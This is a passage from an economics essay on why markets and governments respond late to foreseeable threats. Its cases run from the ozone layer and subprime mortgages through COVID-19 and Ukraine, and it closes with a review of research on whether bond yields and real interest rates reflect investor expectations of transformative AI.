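| No regulator had acted | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
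| Reducing one risk could create another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a corn disease. The real risks include damage to the ozone layer, which some critics still dismissed in 1994, seven years after the Montreal Protocol.

The review classed only 4 of the 88 cases as false alarms, but that share is not a reliable estimate of how often warnings are false. Most of the cases came from a few books by critics of regulation, so they are a sample of complaints about warnings. The rule also leaves a case undecided until there is good evidence of safety, which keeps down the number classed as false. Of the 32 cases that the review classed as either real or false, one in eight was false.

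The review also leaves out warnings that regulators rejected. Large studies found no link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, but the claim that the vaccine causes autism is not on the review's list of false alarms because no government restricted the vaccine. Leaving out such cases makes sense in a study of excessive regulation, but anyone who wants to know whether it is reasonable to ignore warnings needs to count them.

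Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently. They still conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers. They may be right, but they did not count missed dangers by the same method.

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used a better list for this purpose, 31 public controversies about health risks between 1948 and 1971. An earlier researcher had compiled the list by 1977, when the science on many of the controversies was less settled. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. The false-alarm rate was therefore 42% among warnings that attracted enough attention to become controversies.

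Mazur also looked for early signs that a warning was true. Warnings were more often right if the news came from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution than if it came from a government agency or a campaign group. Heavy media coverage made no difference. By this standard, the 1974 paper on CFCs and the Hong Kong estimates of COVID-19 deserved particular attention. But a reader who applied it to Ukraine would have discounted the US government's warnings, which were correct. (Neither review covers wars or financial crashes.)

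### The Challenger accident

A list of late reactions also leaves out the times when investors were quick. The space shuttle Challenger exploded at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986, and the Dow Jones news wire reported it eight minutes later. *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) traces the shares of the four main contractors through the day. At 11:52 the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in Morton Thiokol, one of the four, because sellers far outnumbered buyers.

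| Company | Work on the shuttle | Share price change that day |
|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | Booster rockets | −11.9% |
| Martin Marietta | External fuel tank | −3.3% |
| Rockwell International | Shuttle and main engines | −2.5% |
| Lockheed | Ground support | −2.1% |

More than four months later, a presidential commission concluded that seals in Morton Thiokol's booster rockets had failed in the cold.

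Morton Thiokol also relied more on NASA, which provided 18% of its sales, compared with 9% to 12% for the others. Maloney and Mulherin calculate that this would explain a fall of only about 4.5%. The company lost about $200 million of market value that day, close to their rough estimate of what the accident eventually cost it.

With only four companies to choose from, investors might have picked the right one by luck. Hardly anyone at the time took the fall in its share price as evidence that it was at fault. Only one newspaper reported the difference between the four companies, and several analysts later called the fall an overreaction. The fall looks like much stronger evidence now that we know which company was at fault.

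Maloney and Mulherin could not find out who had brought the information to the market. Some of Morton Thiokol's engineers knew about the problem with the seals and had recommended postponing the launch, but the available records show no trading by company insiders that day.

The case suggests that investors can work out the consequences of a sudden, visible event within hours. It doesn't show that they can foresee one, since Morton Thiokol's share price before the launch gave no sign that investors were worried about the seals. Little about the seals was public then, so investors could have missed the danger even in an efficient market.

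### Was the First World War foreseeable?

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. By 4 August most of Europe's great powers were at war. Ferguson's *Earning from History?* (2008) gives the yields on their government bonds, which rise when the bonds' prices fall.

| Yield (%) | 26 June | 17 July | 24 July | 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3.33 | 3.29 | 3.33 | 3.55 |
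| France | 3.59 | 3.62 | 3.69 | 3.64 |
| Germany | 3.90 | 3.92 | 3.95 | 4.11 |
| Russia | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.24 |
| Austria | 4.71 | 4.94 | 5.00 | 5.13 |

British bonds lost about 6% of their price in the last week of July, after hardly moving for a month. Only Austrian bonds fell noticeably earlier, so investors may have feared a war between Austria and Serbia without expecting it to spread. Prices might have fallen much further, but by 31 July the major stock exchanges in Europe and New York had closed.

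People had known for years that such a war would be ruinous. In *Political Risk and the International Bond Market* (2005), Ferguson reports that *The Economist* considered the damage to financial markets obvious. Ivan Bloch, a businessman in Russia, had argued in 1898 that modern weapons would make any large war end in "the bankruptcy of nations". But Bloch concluded from this that there would be no more large wars, much as some analysts in 2022 thought Putin would not start a war that would be bad for Russia.

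Ferguson argues that the First World War was not very likely beforehand, and that historians make it seem inevitable by listing the crises that led up to it. Part of his evidence is that investors, who were among the best-informed people in the world, did not expect it. If we accept that argument, we can't also treat their calm as evidence that they missed an obvious danger. In *1914 and 2020* (Ferguson, 2020), he gives more weight to the warnings, writing that the war surprised most people "despite numerous warnings".

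Bloch described how much damage a war would do but not how one would begin. Austria's ultimatum to Serbia on 23 July was arguably the first document that pointed clearly to war. If that is the evidence date, bond investors took about a week to react, and 1914 is a poor example of slow recognition.

Investors were more alert before the Second World War. German bonds began to fall in London almost as soon as Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and French bonds began to fall in 1935. *Using Markets to Measure Pre-War Threat Assessments* (2006) reports that bond yields in the Nordic countries also reflected growing fears of war, although historians had long claimed that few people there noticed the danger. Ferguson thinks investors had learned from 1914, and tentatively suggests that such lessons fade after about 25 years.

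*Market anticipations of conflict onsets* (Chadefaux, 2017) used bond yields to study wars between 1816 and 2007 and found that investors tended to underestimate the risk beforehand. Selection could produce a result like this even if investors made no mistakes. Suppose they give each of five crises a 20% chance of war, and one leads to war. Their estimates were right on average, but someone who looks only at the war will think they were much too low. Chadefaux also points out that predicting a war may make it less likely, which would leave mostly unexpected wars in the record.

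*Wars, threats, and the sovereign bond market* (Federle, Greenwood and colleagues, 2026) studies wars and military threats using bond prices going back to 1822. It finds that threats lower the price of the threatened country's bonds but not the price of the threatening country's bonds. This fits the months before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when Ukrainian bonds fell sharply but traders still saw little risk of a Russian default.

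## What the cases share and where they differ

In most of the six cases, people waited a long time and then acted within days or weeks. The lags in brackets run from the evidence date.

| Case | Evidence date | Prices | Institutions | Trigger | Cascade | Lead time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | June 1974 | No clear date | US spray ban, March 1978 (under 4 years); treaty, September 1987 (13 years) | Academy report; later the ozone hole and DuPont's support | Companies and governments followed one another | Hard to date; ozone was only starting to recover in 2005 |
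| Subprime mortgages | August 2005 | Subprime insurance, early 2007 (1½ years); US stocks, October 2007 (26 months) | BNP Paribas freezes funds, August 2007 (2 years) | Bad housing data, visible in the ABX | Lenders refused each other credit | 1½ years for insurance traders, 11 months for stock investors |
| COVID-19 | 27 January 2020 | 24 February (4 weeks) | US emergency, 13 March (6½ weeks) | Italian lockdown | Four-week stock crash | 6 weeks for investors, under 4 for the US government |
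| Ukraine | 10 December 2021 at the latest | Ukrainian bonds, November 2021 (no lag); Russian assets, 24 February 2022 (11 weeks) | Kyiv mobilizes, 24 February 2022 (11 weeks) | The invasion | Russian assets crashed in a day | None for Kyiv |
| Silicon Valley Bank | 18 January 2023 | 9 March (50 days) | Regulator closes the bank, 10 March (51 days) | The bank's announcement of a loss and a share sale | Bank run | About a day |
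| Nvidia | May 2020 | 25 May 2023 (3 years) | Chip buyers, before May 2023 | Nvidia's revenue forecast | One-day jump | Not applicable |
| DeepSeek | Late December 2024 | 27 January 2025 (1 month) | No clear date | Its app topped Apple's chart | One-day fall | Not applicable |
| Software shares | Late 2025 | 3 February 2026 (2 to 3 months) | No clear date | Anthropic's plug-ins | Selling spread through the sector until April | Unknown |

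### Long lags and short cascades

The longest lag was the 13 years governments took to agree on the ozone treaty. That is about 170 times the shortest nonzero lag, the four weeks stock investors took to respond to COVID-19, though this compares governments with investors. Lags in market prices alone range from zero, for Ukrainian bonds, to three years.

A lag also can't last much longer than the threat takes to arrive, because nearly everyone acts once the harm is obvious. A 13-year delay isn't possible with a virus that doubles every six days. Measured in doublings, however, the US government was more than four times slower with COVID-19 than with CFCs. At the growth rate that Leung and Wu estimated, the outbreak would have doubled about 7.4 times before the US declared an emergency. CFC production would have doubled less than twice in the 13 years before the treaty, even at its fast 1960s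 growth rate.

The final stage was usually quick, even in the slowest case. In February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs, and in March its chairman refused. An international panel then announced that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7% to 3%. According to NJIT, three weeks after the refusal DuPont promised to stop, and makers of foam food containers followed in April.

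Subprime is the exception, because a year and a half passed between the first falls in the ABX index and the failure of Lehman Brothers, and different groups of investors and lenders reacted at different times.

The contrast also comes partly from how we pick the dates. A recognition date is the day people visibly began to act, and it is easiest to choose a day when many acted at once. Spray-can emissions of CFCs fell by about 40% between 1973 and 1977, but no single day stands out as the recognition date.

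### Which triggers contained news

| Kind of trigger | Examples | New information about the threat |
|---|---|---|
| New fact | Nvidia's forecast, the 1988 ozone findings, SVB's urgent need for cash | Substantial |
| Public index or front page | The ABX, DeepSeek's app ranking, the EntreMed article | Little |
| Act by an authority | Italian lockdown | Some |
| Act by peers | SVB withdrawals, Johnson Wax dropping CFCs | Little |
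| Visible harm | The invasion of Ukraine, the ozone hole | Substantial |

Events that carried little new information mostly triggered action where the benefit of acting depended on what other people were about to do. EntreMed's shares were worth buying on Monday morning if others would pay more by noon, and money at SVB was safe only if other depositors stayed. A refrigerator maker gains much less from guessing what other people think about ozone. People seem to have needed new facts or actual harm before taking costly steps such as replacing refrigerants or mobilizing an army.

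Long Finance's *Trust & Markets* uses a logic puzzle to explain how repeating a known fact can make people act. Suppose two people on an island have blue eyes and everyone else has brown. The islanders don't know their own eye color and may not discuss it, and anyone who works out that their own eyes are blue must leave that night. Each blue-eyed islander can see the other, so both know that somebody has blue eyes, but neither has a reason to leave. Then a visitor announces in front of everyone that at least one islander has blue eyes.

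Each of the two now reasons that if his own eyes were brown, the other would see no blue eyes and would leave that night. When neither leaves on the first night, both realize that their own eyes are blue, and they leave on the second. Each already knew that somebody had blue eyes, but learned from the announcement that the other knew it too.

Investors were in a similar position with subprime loans. Long Finance cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that found loan quality had worsened for six straight years before the crisis, and that the firms packaging the loans knew this to some extent. The ABX provided a public price, but it fell only after bad news about housing.

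Investors reacted more to authorities' actions than to their warnings. US stocks rose after the WHO declared an emergency over COVID-19 and fell after the Italian lockdown. The action may also have to happen somewhere familiar to investors, since US stocks had not crashed when China sealed off Wuhan earlier.

### Who moved first

In three cases, prices fell first for the assets with the most obvious exposure and later for many others. Ukraine's bonds fell months before Russian assets did. With COVID-19, shares in companies that dealt with China fell before the market as a whole. Ramelli and Wagner found that, on top of the effect of ties to China, a share of foreign revenue one standard deviation above average went with returns about 1.6 percentage points lower. By 21 February about 30% of company calls mentioned the virus, although the S&P 500 had reached a record only two days earlier.

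Subprime bonds also fell before stocks. *The subprime credit crisis and contagion in financial markets* (Longstaff, 2010) found that changes in the ABX subprime index helped predict stock returns up to three weeks ahead in 2007, but the effect faded in 2008.

Longstaff doubts that news traveling from one market to the other explains this. Stocks are much easier to trade than subprime insurance, so stock investors should have reacted to news at once. He thinks it more likely that investors who lost money on subprime had to sell other assets or became less willing to take risks. But he acknowledges that this reasoning assumes efficient markets. If stock investors are slow to understand what a fall in the ABX means for them, we would expect a delay of three weeks.

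Exposed assets probably fall first because their owners have the most to lose and the connection to the shock is easy to work out. But their fall isn't a reliable warning of a wider one, because a shock that stays small also hurts the most exposed companies first. Software shares, for example, fell heavily in February 2026, then recovered by October without a general crash.

### When institutions led prices

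US and British officials were warning of a Russian invasion while investors still saw little risk of a Russian default. AI companies were ordering chips before investors bid up Nvidia's stock. Both groups had information that investors lacked. The officials had secret intelligence, and the companies knew their own purchasing plans.

But inside knowledge doesn't ensure a timely response. The Federal Reserve's examiners had found many of SVB's weaknesses but did not act in time. In stories.finance's *The 2007-08 Subprime Mortgage Meltdown, Personally*, a former analyst at the Swiss bank UBS recalls that a colleague, Tom Zimmerman, began warning about mortgage credit in 2005. In February 2007 Zimmerman named six subprime bonds he expected to default, but the bank's trading floor still lost $45 billion.

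Investors reacted before officials when the evidence was public and officials had to impose burdens on other people. US stocks fell 18 days before the US declared a national emergency over COVID-19, and the ABX fell months before BNP Paribas froze its funds. Investors can sell in seconds without asking anyone, while officials usually have to get several people to agree, and voters may blame them for a false alarm.

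### Distant threats

The best measurement of how investors treat the distant future comes from DellaVigna and Pollet, who found that share prices reflected predictable demographic changes in demand only about five years ahead. For each year, they forecast later demand using only information available at the time.

Their main test covered 1974 to 2003 and used the 20 of their 48 industries whose predicted demand growth varied most each year. They fitted the equation

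abnormal return next year = γ + δ₀*S* + δ₁*L*,

where *S* is predicted annual demand growth over the next five years and *L* is predicted annual growth over the five years after that. An abnormal return is what an industry's shares earn beyond what we would expect from movements in the whole market. If prices already reflected both forecasts, δ₀ and δ₁ would be zero, but if investors looked only five years ahead, δ₁ would be positive.

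DellaVigna and Pollet estimated δ₀ at −1.5 (standard error 4.3), which is indistinguishable from zero, and δ₁ at 8.9 (standard error 4.0). So one extra percentage point of annual growth in the more distant period went with about 9 extra points of return in the coming year, though the plausible range is roughly 1 to 17. One point is a large difference for demographic demand, and a more typical difference of 0.6 points went with about 5 extra points of return.

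When each future year was tested separately, growth four to eight years ahead predicted returns, most strongly at seven years. Apparently, prices already included growth in the next few years, and investors had not yet begun to think about growth more than eight years away.

The ignored information mattered for profits. An extra percentage point of demand growth raised an industry's return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' investment) from about 11% to 14%.

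The result is not very robust. After DellaVigna and Pollet adjusted for the average return in each industry and each year, δ₁ fell to 6.9 and was only marginally significant. A trading strategy based on the forecasts did well after 1974, but from 1939 to 2003 it earned about 4% a year, which could have been luck.

Still, the pattern is hard to explain unless investors look only a limited distance ahead. These trades paid off within a year, so even fund managers judged on annual results had reason to make them. Investors didn't miss growth in the next five years, so a general tendency to overlook slow changes wouldn't explain the pattern either. An unmeasured risk could explain it, but only if that risk was related to growth five to ten years ahead and not to nearer growth.

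Distance in time could help explain the delay over ozone, since scientists expected the loss to build up over many decades. It can't explain most of the other lags, because the mortgage losses, the pandemic, the war and the bank failure all came within about three years of their evidence dates. Demographic forecasts mostly concern people who are already alive, so they are much more certain than a forecast of war.

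### Other reasons for delay

A lack of recent precedent probably slowed people down too. On 15 January 2020, the World Economic Forum published its annual report on global risks. Ramelli and Wagner note that the five risks it ranked most likely were all environmental, while infectious disease ranked tenth for impact and was rated quite unlikely.

A misleading precedent can be worse than none. *The Subprime Panic* (Gorton 2008) describes how subprime loans worked as intended from 1998 to 2006 because house prices kept rising. Borrowers refinanced at least half of the loans within five years, so the loans looked safer than they were. Ukrainian commanders had been fighting in Donbas since 2014, which may be one reason they expected the next attack there rather than on Kyiv.

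How difficult or harmful it would be to act also matters. Pessimists had few ways to bet against subprime bonds before 2006, and Zelensky worried that a public warning of war would hurt Ukraine. But this doesn't explain every delay. Companies could move their money out of SVB fairly easily, and most customers still waited until the last day or two.

Distrust of the source doesn't seem to determine whether a lag lasts weeks or years. The warning about Ukraine came from the US government and the one about SVB from a short seller. Distrust of these sources gave people a reason to dismiss the warnings, yet both lags were under three months. The warning about CFCs came from university chemists writing in *Nature*, and the treaty took 13 years. Distrust may still stop people from using the time they have.

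The clearest evidence concerns substitutes. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, where they were easy to replace, more than nine years before it agreed to limit them in refrigerators.

Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that progress on alternatives made political action easier, and that this progress began long before the treaty. The alternatives did not have to be ready. DuPont had already called for a total phase-out when the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported in March 1988 that substitutes for key uses were still at least five years away. Apparently, expecting to have something to sell was enough for the company. The threat of regulation also encouraged companies to look for substitutes, so it is hard to say how much each caused the other.

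Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, points out that limits on CFCs and on greenhouse gases both require people alive now to pay to protect later generations. The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously, but the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. The delay before the benefits arrive therefore can't alone explain how governments respond. Replacing fossil fuels would have been far more expensive than replacing CFCs, which fits the idea that substitutes matter, although the two treaties also differed in other ways.

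### What eight episodes can prove

The five possible reasons for delay can combine in 32 ways if each is either present or absent, but there are only eight episodes, counting the AI reactions separately. The ozone case arguably has three of the reasons: a distant threat, no precedent and no ready substitute for most uses. Nobody can tell from that case alone how many years each one added.

The most exposed assets fell first in all three cases where prices later fell more widely, but even a pattern without exceptions is weak evidence when it rests on three cases. If this happened in only 37% of such shocks, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing it in all three (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The episodes also aren't independent, since many of the same investors took part in all three AI reactions. And people tend to remember a shock because the reaction was late, so these lags are probably longer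 than average.

Comparing spray cans with refrigerators avoids some of these problems because both cases involved the same evidence, chemicals and government, although sprays were also easier to do without.

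## Whether interest rates reflect advanced AI

Nvidia's shares can rise sharply because investors expect it to sell more chips, even if they think AI will barely affect the rest of the economy. To find out whether investors expect AI to transform the whole economy, some economists look at real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation. Governments borrow for 30 years or more, so the rates on their bonds should depend partly on what lenders expect life to be like decades from now.

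The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed this test in a blog post in January 2023 and concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI soon. They defined transformative AI as AI that would either raise world economic growth to at least 30% a year or wipe out humanity. They set out the theory in more detail in the academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), which they revised in June 2026.

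### Why riches and extinction would both raise rates

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and may want to borrow and spend some of the money early. People who expect everyone to be dead by then have no reason to save either. Either belief makes people less willing to lend, so borrowers have to pay more interest. Share prices are harder to interpret because extinction would make shares worthless, while fast growth might make them more valuable.

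The argument comes down to a standard formula:

r ≈ ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²V.

In words, the real interest rate equals impatience, plus the risk of extinction, plus the effect of growth, minus an allowance for uncertainty. The symbols mean the following:

- *r* is the real interest rate.
- ρ (rho) is impatience, or how much people prefer having something now to having it a year later.
- δ (delta) is the chance each year that everybody dies.
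- *g* is the expected yearly growth in how much people consume.
- γ (gamma) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer.
- *V* is the variance of growth, a measure of how uncertain it is.

(The academic version includes δ in ρ and writes γ as 1/σ, which gives the same result.)

Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is 1, and people are certain that consumption will grow by 2% a year and that humanity will not go extinct. The real interest rate is then 1% + 2% = 3%. If they are certain of 30% growth instead, the rate is 31%. If growth stays at 2% but there is a 5% chance of extinction each year, the rate is 8%. Real rates in the data that Chow and his co-authors used never exceeded 5%.

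Uncertainty about growth lowers interest rates, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. If γ is 2 and people expect growth of 10% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, expected growth adds 20 points to the rate and uncertainty subtracts 8.

Earlier economists found a weak or even negative link between growth and real interest rates. Chow and colleagues argue that this was because most had to guess how much inflation lenders expected. Their own study used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Forecasts from 89 countries showed a similar link. But the bond data cover only a few decades, and none of these countries came close to 30% growth.

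There is even less evidence on how the risk of human extinction affects interest rates. Chow and colleagues found essentially no research on it, so they relied on studies of how people's own life expectancy affects their choices. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

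### How high rates ought to be

The blog post also calculates how much various beliefs should add to the 30-year real interest rate, assuming that AI has a 15% chance of causing extinction if it arrives.

| Chance that transformative AI arrives | Added to the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | About 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
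| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

As a rule of thumb, the rate rises by about the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives. A 50% chance over five years is about 13% a year, so it adds about 13 percentage points. The rate rises because a dollar repaid after the transformation is worth almost nothing to the lender, who will be either dead or extremely rich. It therefore depends little on which of those outcomes investors expect. In the 45% case, going from no chance of extinction to certain extinction raises the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

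The US 30-year real interest rate rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.75% on 31 March 2026. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin noted that this was the highest rate in 20 to 25 years. He still considered it within historical norms and far too low for investors who expected 30% growth within a decade or two. He thought the rise since the pandemic was probably due to central banks fighting inflation. He also said that growth of 5% a year would be astounding by American standards but hard to detect from interest rates.

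The rate has risen 1.15 points since the end of 2022, about as much as a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would add. Investors may have started to take that possibility seriously, but the rise is equally consistent with their ignoring it while something else pushed rates up. To distinguish between these explanations, economists have looked at what happened to bonds when news about AI arrived.

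### Bond yields around new AI models

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bonds around 30 dates on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major AI model. Their July 2026 version covers November 2022 to December 2025. On average, yields at some maturities fell by more than ten basis points (a tenth of a percentage point) between six weeks before a release and six weeks after it. A fall of that size raises the price of a 20-year bond with a single payment at maturity by about 2%. Inflation-linked bonds also gained.

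Most of the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because companies gave some outside testers early access to their models and news leaked out.

To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with as many dates per year as there were real releases, and measured how yields moved around them. For a window of 15 trading days on either side, and after adjusting for the number of bonds they tested, random dates gave a result this extreme about 4% of the time. For a window of 30 trading days the figure was 13%, which is not strong evidence against luck.

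Separating the releases by how forecasts changed made the result clearer. Users of Metaculus had been predicting when a company would announce the first general AI system. Their median date moved earlier around the time of 17 releases, which suggests that those models were better than they had expected, and later around the time of the other 13. Yields fell substantially around the 17 releases and hardly changed around the other 13. Random dates produced a fall as large as the one around the 17 releases less than 1% of the time with the shorter window and 4% of the time with the longer one.

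Bond yields move for many reasons, and some of the releases came close to other events that could have moved them. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Andrews and Farboodi show that leaving out that date, or any other single date, makes little difference to the result, but leaving out certain sets of two or three makes it statistically insignificant. Sixteen of the 30 releases came in 2025, so the average trading day that year fell within almost four of the longer windows. Andrews and Farboodi use a statistical method that allows for this overlap, but it assumes that investors respond in the same way to every release, and they acknowledge that it is imperfect.

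### Why good news might lower rates

The direction is a puzzle. If faster AI progress brings either riches or extinction closer, the formula implies that yields should have risen.

In the simplest model, falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth or think extreme outcomes are less likely. Andrews and Farboodi count extinction and unlimited abundance as extreme outcomes. They calculate that, to explain the fall in yields, the average AI release would have had to lower expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, this adds up to a reduction of 1.5 points in expected annual growth or 2.9 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome.

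Both possibilities are hard to believe. In the first, investors who began by expecting 2% growth would now expect 0.5%, after three years of rapid progress in AI. In the second, they would have initially expected at least a 2.9% chance per year of extreme outcomes, which should have made real rates much higher in 2022 than they were.

Other economists have suggested reasons yields could fall even though investors expect AI to speed up growth. One is that the gains could be unequal. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI automates most human labor and growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe bonds falls to nearly zero. This can happen if the people who buy safe bonds own few of the assets that benefit from AI. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, bond buyers who expect their own consumption to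 shrink by 1% a year will accept a rate of zero, however fast other people's consumption grows.

Chow and his co-authors anticipated part of this objection in 2023. They argued that bond prices depend most on the wealthiest investors, who would want to spend their future riches early, and that growth of 30% would be impossible unless most people benefited. The disagreement depends largely on whether the winners would borrow enough from everyone else to push the rate back up.

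The economist Ricardo Caballero has proposed that AI could cause a savings glut. Wealthy people save a larger share of what they have, so if most of the gains from AI go to them, they will have more money to lend and interest rates will fall. His account is more optimistic than Maresca's, because ordinary people can also expect to become better off.

Hanno Lustig, Howard Kung and James Paron think the explanation may be that AI makes US government debt safer, an idea introduced in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Faster growth would bring in more tax revenue, so investors would accept a lower yield for lending to a heavily indebted government. If that were the main reason, however, insurance against a US government default should have become cheaper around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in its price.

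None of these explanations shows why yields fell around the "faster" releases but did not rise around the "slower" ones. Part of the reason may be that the "slower" releases were mislabeled and in fact slightly raised expectations of AI progress. Metaculus also asks whether AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040, and forecasters raised that probability by an average of 1.3 points around the "faster" releases and 0.5 points around the "slower" ones.

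*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) compared releases of closed models, which a company keeps on its own computers, with releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. Andrews and Farboodi report that it found falling yields around closed releases and rising yields around open ones, another pattern that any explanation has to fit. All the releases in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample came from companies whose flagship models were closed.

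This could support the idea of unequal gains, since a closed model's profits go mostly to its owner, while an open one lets many companies compete. Alternatively, investors might worry that nobody can control a dangerous model once anyone can download it, and a higher risk of extinction would raise yields. The direction of yields alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The pattern may also be fragile, because Andrews and Farboodi got similar overall results when they added releases by Meta and DeepSeek, whose flagship models were open.

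### The rise since 2020

Long-term real rates have risen during the AI boom, which is odd if AI news tends to lower yields. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) looked for the cause in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*. They studied r*, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had faded. Nobody can observe r* directly, so they used four models to estimate it each day from bond prices. The models estimate the rate investors expect five to ten years ahead, after removing the extra return investors demand for risk. All four estimates had risen by roughly one percentage point from their lows in 2020 or 2021.

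Christensen and Rudebusch then added up how much r* changed in the three days around each piece of news and ignored all other days.

| Days counted | Average change in r*, from its low to September 2025 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All days | +1.16 |
| Around 52 pieces of news about the federal budget | +0.23 |
| Around 26 AI model releases | −0.28 |
| Around Federal Reserve policy meetings | −0.23 |

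Depending on the model, r* fell by 0.23 to 0.35 points around AI releases. So investors don't seem to have pushed up long-run rates in response to these releases, and the rise in rates remains largely unexplained. Much of the rise also came too early for AI to be the obvious cause, since it was concentrated in 2021 to 2023 and ChatGPT wasn't released until the end of November 2022.

This partly confirms the result of Andrews and Farboodi, but it isn't an independent test, because the two studies use nearly the same release dates. Christensen and Rudebusch criticize the longer windows in the earlier study because unrelated news is more likely to affect yields over several weeks. But their own three-day windows will miss most of the response if investors learn about a model before its release or take weeks to work out what it means. The statistical evidence is also modest, since only one of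 the four estimates of r* is significant at the usual 5% level.

Both studies measure only how investors respond to releases. Investors may form their views of AI mainly from company earnings, rumors or their own use of the technology. In that case AI could have been pushing rates up on other days, and Christensen and Rudebusch acknowledge that their method would miss such gradual learning.

Some people think AI is raising interest rates, mainly because technology companies are borrowing so much to build data centers. A Reuters column cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of $7.6 trillion in AI investment over five years and describes a growing consensus that AI will push up r*. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, has modestly raised his long-run estimate because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chair, argues that AI will instead lower costs and allow lower rates.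 Even if data centers are raising rates, that would show only that companies want to borrow, which they might do for a profitable technology that is far from transformative.

### A bet that may never pay

The case for learning from interest rates depends on traders being able to profit by correcting rates that are wrong. A trader who thinks transformative AI is near can sell long-term bonds short and gain if rates rise. Chow and colleagues calculated that a rise of 3 percentage points would cut the value of one fund of long-dated inflation-linked bonds by about 60%. They estimated that if rates were too low by that much, traders who recognized the mistake could together gain at least $1 trillion from US government bonds alone.

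A trader who correctly bets on advanced AI may not benefit from winning, because the AI could kill everyone or make everyone so rich that the winnings hardly matter. The bet is worth making only if other investors come to expect advanced AI while money is still useful.

Chow and his co-authors reply that rates would probably rise before AI transformed the world, because investors would notice it coming. The trader would miss out only if AI went from harmless to overwhelming almost overnight. They add that a trader can profit whatever other investors believe, by borrowing money and spending it now. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and borrows $10 at no interest expects to repay only $5 on average.

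The reply is reasonable but doesn't remove the problem. Few people can borrow for decades at close to the government's rate. Short sellers who bet correctly but too early can run out of cash, as Shleifer and Vishny's traders did, and this trade could take many years. If investors recognized transformative AI only a few weeks before it arrived, as they did with the pandemic, a fund would have to hold the position all those years before it could profit.

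Making money on the trade wouldn't prove much either. The rise in the 30-year rate from 1.6% to 2.75% would have lowered the price of such a fund by about 23%, so anyone who bet against the fund at the end of 2022 was probably ahead by March 2026. But Halperin himself doesn't think AI was the main reason for the rise.

### Investors with no opinion

The interest rate would also be a poor guide if most bond buyers have never thought seriously about transformative AI. An investor who has never considered it will accept the same yield as one who has concluded that it is unlikely. Pension funds buy long-term bonds to match the pensions they owe, and banks hold them partly to satisfy regulators. DellaVigna and Pollet found that stock investors ignored even predictable demographic changes more than about five years away, and the effects of AI are much harder to predict.

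Chow and colleagues point out, however, that rates will rise as long as professional investors look ahead, even if ordinary savers never do. The yield movements that Andrews and Farboodi found are the best evidence that some bond investors respond to AI. But yields moved in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts, so these investors probably weren't expecting shared wealth or extinction.

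Investors who expect an AI boom might still not push rates up. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". The formula assumes that people value an extra dollar less as they get richer, and Chow and his co-authors accept that this could fail. If AI creates new products such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, people might want money in the future as much as they do now, and would keep saving for it. The same could happen if people care mainly about being richer than their neighbors, because growth that lifts everyone equally would not make them feel richer. Neither exception applies to extinction, so expecting it should still raise rates.

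### What a change of mind would look like

Interest rates could rise only slightly even if investors expect much faster growth, because that growth is uncertain. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer from spending on AI that long-term growth should average about 7% a year, but with great risk. In their model, this raises the safe interest rate by only about half a percentage point. If people were certain of 7% growth instead of 2%, the rate would rise by about 5 points. A rise of half a point would be easy to miss among the effects of inflation, government debt and central bank policy.

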